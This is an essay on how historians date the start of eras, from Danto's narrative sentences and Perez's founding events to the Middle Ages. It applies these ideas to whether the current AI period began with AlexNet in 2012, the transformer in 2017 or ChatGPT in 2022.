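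Danto used the term "narrative sentence" for a sentence that describes an event by referring to something later. "The Industrial Revolution began in 1760" is an example. It describes the changes of the 1760s as the first part of something larger, most of which had not happened yet. Mokyr points out that even in 1815 nobody could tell whether progress in manufacturing would last, and that some economists expected it to stop. Earlier periods of growth had ended in stagnation. If this one had stagnated in 1820, historians might now write about a cotton boom that began in the 1780s and attach no special significance to 1760.

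A starting date can change even if nobody made a mistake. In November 1941, a careful historian would have counted two wars, one between Japan and China since July 1937 and one in Europe since September 1939. The next month, Japan attacked American and British territory in the Pacific, which joined the two wars. Some historians now date the start of the Second World War to 1937, a change that required no new information about the events of that July.

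*What did Danto show?* separates not knowing the future from not having the right concept in mind, two problems that are easily confused. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours examining rocks in a Welsh valley and missed the plain marks of a glacier. The glacier was already in the past, but they were not thinking in terms of glaciers. An observer in 1760 would have faced both problems, because the future was open and the concept of an industrial revolution did not exist. French writers began to speak of a "révolution industrielle" only in the 1820s, according to Coleman, and the phrase remained rare in English until the 1880s.

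The essay also disputes Danto's claim that the difficulty is unique to history. When a population of animals splits in two, even a biologist with perfect information cannot yet say whether a new species has begun to form, because that depends on whether the groups stay apart for many generations. This seems right, and it applies equally to economists studying AI. Someone in 2026 with complete records of every AI company and employer would have the same problem as the Chronicler.

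### Single founding events

One way to choose a date is to look for an event from which the rest followed. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez divides the period since the eighteenth century into five technological revolutions and gives each a founding event.

| Year | Founding event | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Arkwright's cotton mill opens at Cromford | Mechanised industry |
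| 1829 | Trial of the *Rocket* locomotive | Steam power and railways |
| 1875 | Andrew Carnegie opens a steelworks near Pittsburgh | Steel, electricity and heavy engineering |
| 1908 | Ford produces the first Model T | Cars, oil and mass production |
| 1971 | Intel announces its microprocessor | Computers and telecommunications |

Perez looks for the moment when entrepreneurs could see that a new set of technologies was powerful and cheap enough to build a business on. Her dates therefore help explain why investment came when it did. The event that marks this moment does not have to be an invention. Trains had run before the *Rocket*, and people had bought cars before the Model T.

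One weakness of dating a change from a single event is that historians can identify the event only in hindsight. Intel designed its 1971 chip for a Japanese company that made desktop calculators. "The computer age began with a calculator part" is a narrative sentence, meaning that it describes an event in terms of what came later. A sensible observer at the time could have chosen many other promising components. Dating from a single event can also give one firm or inventor credit for work that many people were doing.

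### Events from several domains

No single event ended the Middle Ages, so historians usually cite several, drawn from politics, technology, exploration and religion. The Ottomans captured Constantinople in 1453, Johannes Gutenberg finished printing his Bible by about 1455, Christopher Columbus first crossed the Atlantic in 1492, and Martin Luther published his criticisms of the Church in 1517. Together, these events are stronger evidence that an era was ending than any one of them would be alone.

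Using four years instead of one makes the date less precise. Their average is 1479, when no comparable event took place, and leaving out Luther moves it to 1467. Giving the range, 1453 to 1517, is more honest. The date also depends on the place. Historians of England often end the Middle Ages in 1485, when Henry Tudor won the throne, but that event meant little in Italy.

Historians date a change from a founding event when they want to claim that the event caused what followed. Other historians can dispute this by showing that the later changes would have happened anyway. A cluster of events suits the claim that many parts of life changed at around the same time, whether or not they had a common cause.

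### 2012, 2017 and 2022

Analysts most often date the present period of AI from one of three events. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in an image-recognition contest, where it had an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the next best entry. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. In 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT.

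Perez's test favours 2012, when AlexNet appeared, or 2022, when ChatGPT did, depending on whose attention counts. The Toronto researchers trained AlexNet on two graphics cards made for video games, which showed that the method was cheap as well as powerful, and Google bought their company within months. ChatGPT had the same effect on far more businesses. The transformer fits the test less well because it was a technical advance in machine translation, and few people outside the field reacted to it for several years. AlexNet is probably closest to Perez's other cases, since the microprocessor also impressed specialists long before it impressed the public.

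Alternatively, AI may need no founding event of its own. Language models run on descendants of the 1971 chip, so a historian could treat them as a late stage of the computer revolution. The R Street Institute asks whether AI begins a new arc of change or extends an existing one. It warns that many famous revolutions left daily life much as it was. An English labourer who lived from 1760 to 1820 might have heard of steam engines but still been digging ditches when he died.

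The three candidates do not make a good cluster, because two of them come from the same domain, research. Their average is exactly 2017 only by coincidence, so it does not support choosing the transformer. A proper cluster might include the transformer for technology, ChatGPT for public use, the EU AI Act (which entered into force in August 2024) for law, and the tentative date of 2024 for AI's effect on young employees for work. These dates range from 2017 to 2024.

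Any such list is likely to be incomplete, because only fourteen years have passed since AlexNet. In 1467, fourteen years after the fall of Constantinople, an observer could have known about only two of the four events that now mark the end of the Middle Ages. Columbus's voyage of 1492 and Luther's theses of 1517 were still decades away.

### The objection that dates are mere convention

Some historians think there is no correct date to find. Mokyr writes that, strictly speaking, the Industrial Revolution did not "happen"; a series of events took place, and later historians found it convenient to give them a name. He thinks no test can decide whether the slow growth of national income or the fast growth of cotton and patents is the true measure. Danto saw an element of "sheer arbitrariness" in how people organise the past into stories.

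The uses of the name support this view. Coleman traces how Friedrich Engels, writing in 1845, described the Industrial Revolution as the event that created the working class, and how the political left told it as a story of catastrophe for more than a century. From the 1970s, as the old industries closed and British governments promoted free enterprise, the right retold the same events as a story of achievement.

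But this does not mean that every date is equally good. *Danto's Dialectic* interprets Danto as arguing that the conditions sceptics treat as barriers to historical knowledge are what make it possible. For example, only someone who knows that the Thirty Years' War ended in 1648 can understand what began in 1618. In *Knowledge and Narrative*, van den Akker (2025) similarly defends historical narrative as a way of knowing.

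A date can help rule out causes. According to one influential theory, English growth began because the Glorious Revolution of 1688 limited the power of the king and made property more secure. If productivity had already been growing since 1600, the revolution cannot have started that growth, though it may have helped it continue, and the Reformation, printing and overseas trade become better candidates. A date set only by convention, like the first day of a tax year, could not support this conclusion. The conclusion also depends on the date being right, and the estimates leave about a one-in-four chance that the break came in 1680 or later.

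The candidates for AI also differ in what they can explain, since a founding event cannot account for anything that came before it.

| Development | After AlexNet (2012)? | After the transformer (2017)? | After ChatGPT (2022)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate's neural system, 2016 | Yes | No | No |
| Preview of GitHub Copilot, 2021 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fall in questions on Stack Overflow, from December 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

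By this measure, the earliest date always ranks first, so 1971 would rank above all three. An explanation therefore also has to account for timing. AlexNet helps explain why Google rebuilt its translator in 2016 rather than 2006, but not why programmers stopped posting questions in the weeks after ChatGPT's release rather than in 2015. ChatGPT explains the second change very well but does not explain the first at all. The better date depends on which of these changes an analyst wants to understand, but a year such as 2005 would explain neither.

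A fair test of a date is whether it fits evidence that was not used to choose it, since hindsight makes it easy to pick a date and list whatever followed. The date of 1600 fits such evidence reasonably well. Bouscasse and colleagues derived it from wages and population, and a separate study of occupations found that the share of English workers in farming began its long decline at about the same time. The evidence for 2022 is mixed. Marker words in biomedical papers and machine-written comments on Reddit both began to rise within months of ChatGPT's release, as expected if the date is right, but job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI had started to fall more than half a year before the release.
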